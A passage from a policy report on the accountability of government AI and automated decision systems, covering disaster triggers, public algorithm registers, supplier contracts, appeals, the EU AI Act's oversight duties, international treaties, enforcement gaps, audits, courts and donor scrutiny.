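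The two methods can be combined. Thompson and Gibbins describe graded triggers, which release cheap steps such as checking staff availability at low confidence and costly ones such as evacuation only at high confidence. Under the cost-loss rule, a step that costs a twentieth of the loss it avoids is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 5%. An agency could automate the cheap steps and leave the costly ones to a committee, which would have to give reasons whether it stopped them or went ahead. Thompson and Gibbins caution that new schemes may need to be simpler than this.

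A trigger needs a tested model and trustworthy measurements, while a committee needs members who can refuse a minister. Such members may be scarce in a small country where every expert works for the state, so the committee could invite someone from a neighbouring country's weather service, who could disagree without losing their job.

### Public registers

A register lists the algorithms that a government uses, so that journalists, courts and the people affected know what to ask about. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that 58% had some framework on AI transparency, but only 18% required their governments to disclose the algorithms they use. This was the weakest result of any measure in the index.

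Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for internal use. Each entry describes what the system does and who built it. Entries also have fields for data sources and use of personal information, but almost a quarter did not specify the data.

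The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, when they may use their own judgement, or how uncertain the output is. For example, the entry for a system that checks the identity documents of people who need a social insurance number stresses speed and does not mention that a bad photograph or a new kind of forgery could mislead the system. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes systems visible without giving people a way to contest anything. They studied the register and not the systems, so departments may train their staff well but not mention it in the entries.

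Colombia requires more disclosure. In 2025 its attorney general's office and ombudsman directed public bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and to provide access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. Families in Telangana received neither the code nor an explanation. For people harmed by a system, the most useful additions to any register would be the office responsible for the system, its latest measured error rate and where to complain.

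Registers of government AI systems depend on departments reporting honestly. If a government will not publish one, tender notices are a rough substitute. The World Bank, for example, identified thousands of AI purchases by sorting contracts. This method misses free tools and secret purchases, which in Albania would include some made by AKSHI, the state IT agency.

### Supplier contracts

An agency that buys a model needs the right to examine it and the ability to change suppliers. The World Bank advises that the government should own the logs, settings and record of past corrections, in formats it can move to another supplier. Contracts should avoid exclusivity and let the government invite new bids. If a system decides who is eligible for aid, the agency should be able to replace it without rebuilding everything around it.

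A court may also want portable logs long after the contract has ended. A clause in the original contract giving auditors access would have removed Telangana's excuse for withholding its software. The government can require the supplier to document its training data and test the model on local cases before the agency relies on it.

Waiting until the tender to negotiate contract terms may be too late. The World Bank warns that during free pilots and donor-funded packages, a system builds up records and connections that make it hard to drop, so the agency has effectively chosen the supplier before any tender. More and more trade agreements also restrict governments from demanding source code. The bank recommends exempting public procurement and law enforcement from such restrictions.

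A small ministry may have to accept a global company's standard terms. Several ministries together would have more influence, and the World Bank points to GAVI, the alliance that pools poorer countries' demand for vaccines, as a model for joint purchasing of AI. Thompson and Gibbins recommend that disaster agencies keep models that nobody can inspect out of critical systems. They also want free models to stay free permanently, since a supplier can withdraw a charitable offer. Someone still has to examine published code, and a weather service without staff who can do this could ask a university to run the tests.

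### Routes of appeal

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know about it. Of 121 economies in a World Bank database, 43 require organisations to tell people when they are subject to one. The notice should give the reason for the decision and the data behind it. Bismillah Bee, for example, needed a car's registration number to show that it belonged to somebody else.

The person who hears the appeal needs the log, independence from the office that made the decision, and the power to reverse that decision. In the welfare cases, a rule letting families keep their ration cards until their appeals ended would also have helped, because delay would then have burdened the state more than the family. A rule requiring tribunals to publish their rulings would have let other Australians cite Terry Carney's decisions against Robodebt.

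Even a good appeal system corrects errors only for people who appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 families, 1,000 of them wrongly, and one in twenty of those wrongly refused appeals. A perfect tribunal would correct 50 mistakes and leave 950. If inspectors instead visited 400 refused families chosen at random, they would find about 40 errors and could estimate the error rate at roughly 7% to 13%. The agency could then fix the cause for everyone. Such inspections need a few inspectors and a list of refusals, so they can partly substitute for tribunals in states that lack them.

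Appeals work badly for emergencies, since nobody can contest a missing flood warning in time. But residents can contest the plan if they are allowed to request a review of a threshold or of a map that leaves out their village. Insurance like Malawi's needs a written appeal procedure, which Malawi's policy lacked.

### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act sets some of the most detailed duties. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

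An amending law postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that assess welfare claims, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's list covers systems that dispatch emergency services but does not mention flood forecasts. Lim describes disaster decision systems in general as high-risk under the Act, which seems too broad, since a model that only advises a minister on evacuation may well fall outside the list. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. The judge in Valencia was still looking for messages nearly two years after the flood, and Australia's royal commission on Robodebt reported eight years after the scheme began.

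Green's objection that people often cannot do the supervising such rules assume also applies to Article 14. The Act partly addresses this by giving duties to the supplier and the employer as well as the person supervising the AI. But it does not require an agency to prove, before it starts using a system, that its own staff catch errors.

Canada sets stricter requirements for automated decision systems that could do more harm. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge the result. A poorer government could copy the questionnaire cheaply, but departments fill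 it in themselves, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the answers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has violated can get a remedy and enough information to contest the decision, though each country chooses how. The World Bank lists Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay among the signatories outside Europe, and Bangladesh has signalled that it intends to ratify.

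The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It then binds only the countries that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. It gives individuals no international court to complain to, but a reformer in a ratifying state can still use it to ask parliament what remedy the government has provided.

The African Union endorsed its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages members to write national plans, look for gaps in existing laws and build skills and data, but has no penalties. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the Union endorsed a declaration in Kigali that calls for safeguards but is also largely non-binding. The Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data has firmer rules for the states that have ratified it. It protects people from decisions that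 have legal or serious effects and are based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not cover decisions that an official signs on a system's advice.

### Rules without enforcement

Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks were not binding, compared with 42% elsewhere. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies. The researchers relied on public evidence up to September 2025, so they may have missed work that governments did not publish. They also found credible evidence that 35 governments had themselves used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks, more than half of them involving mass biometric surveillance.

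The World Bank reports a similar gap in data protection. In an assessment of 53 economies, countries at every income level fell short of the minimum practices needed to enforce their rules, even where the laws were sound. About 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Rich countries also struggle with enforcement. In 2022 Italy's regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but the fine remains unenforced.

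Some argue that a state should not pass rules it cannot enforce, because officials can then point to the law as if it protected people. The World Bank warns against copying other countries' best practices without the capacity to carry them out. Others argue that even an unenforced law gives a court or regulator something to use later. In 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises. Senegal's data protection commission stopped an employer from monitoring staff with facial recognition. Both used general privacy rules, without needing an AI act.

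These examples concern private companies, but a regulator who can stop a start-up may not be able to stop the interior ministry. A government with little money would do better to commit several years of funding to one regulator than to write a long AI law. Ministers could then not punish the regulator in the next budget. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision, are a popular alternative. In finance, they have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each to run, and the World Bank notes that they can take staff away from ordinary supervision.

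### Auditors, courts and lenders' complaint bodies

Audit offices can examine a system before it harms enough people to cause a scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used and found that six did not meet basic requirements. An audit office needs legal access to the supplier's records, and staff or consultants who understand them. It also needs somebody to act on its findings, which Libya's Audit Bureau lacked when it reported on the dams above Derna. A rule requiring the ministry to reply publicly by a fixed date would have identified an official who knew about the findings, though it would not have repaired the dams.

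Courts outside a country can sometimes hear cases that its own courts will not. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered mudslides that killed at least eight people in Tyrnauz in 2000. A state institute had warned the authorities to repair a damaged mud barrier and set up observation posts, but they did neither. The court found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect residents and failing to investigate the deaths properly.

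That judgment suggests that ignoring an official forecast can breach human rights law, whether the forecast comes from a geologist or a model. The judgment took nearly eight years, and Russia has since left the court's jurisdiction. In Africa, individuals can take a case directly to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights only if their state has agreed, and several states have withdrawn their agreement. West Africans have an easier route through the regional ECOWAS Court, which hears human rights complaints without requiring people to go through national courts first, but governments often ignore its rulings.

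Development lenders have their own complaint bodies. Residents who think a project funded by the World Bank has harmed them can ask its Inspection Panel to examine whether the bank followed its own policies. The panel reports to the bank's board. If the bank paid for a faulty flood-warning system, the panel could ask why bank staff approved it, but could not discipline a minister who ignored a warning. The panel also has no role when a government buys the system with its own money.

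### Whether outside forums help or replace domestic ones

Donor scrutiny has had some successes. US-funded FEWS NET forced the review that confirmed famine in Zamzam after Sudan's government had refused to accept the evidence. German donors were a main reason evaluators asked Philippine residents about early action at all. Where parliament does not meet or courts fear the army, an outside forum is often the only one available. National courts can also use the logs that donors demand.

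Critics reply that officials learn to satisfy whoever pays. A disaster agency with six donors may spend its best staff on six sets of reports, in a language that few residents read, while a member of parliament who asks the same questions gets no answer. Donors also have their own interests. When Malawi's government challenged an insurer's decision, Germany, which had helped fund the insurer, argued publicly against setting a precedent for renegotiation. The World Bank lends for digital systems, advises governments on regulating them and recommends that development banks continue to spread norms on AI.

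Voters can remove a minister, but a donor can usually only withdraw money, which first harms people waiting for food or a warning. Officials know that this harm may make donors hesitate to withdraw it.

Which side is right probably depends on whom the donor shares its evaluations with. If it sends each one to the national audit office and parliament the day it arrives, in a language that residents use, domestic forums gain evidence they could not have afforded to collect. If only the donor and the ministry see the evaluations, the donor has taken over the questioning, and nobody in the country has the file when the donor's programme ends.
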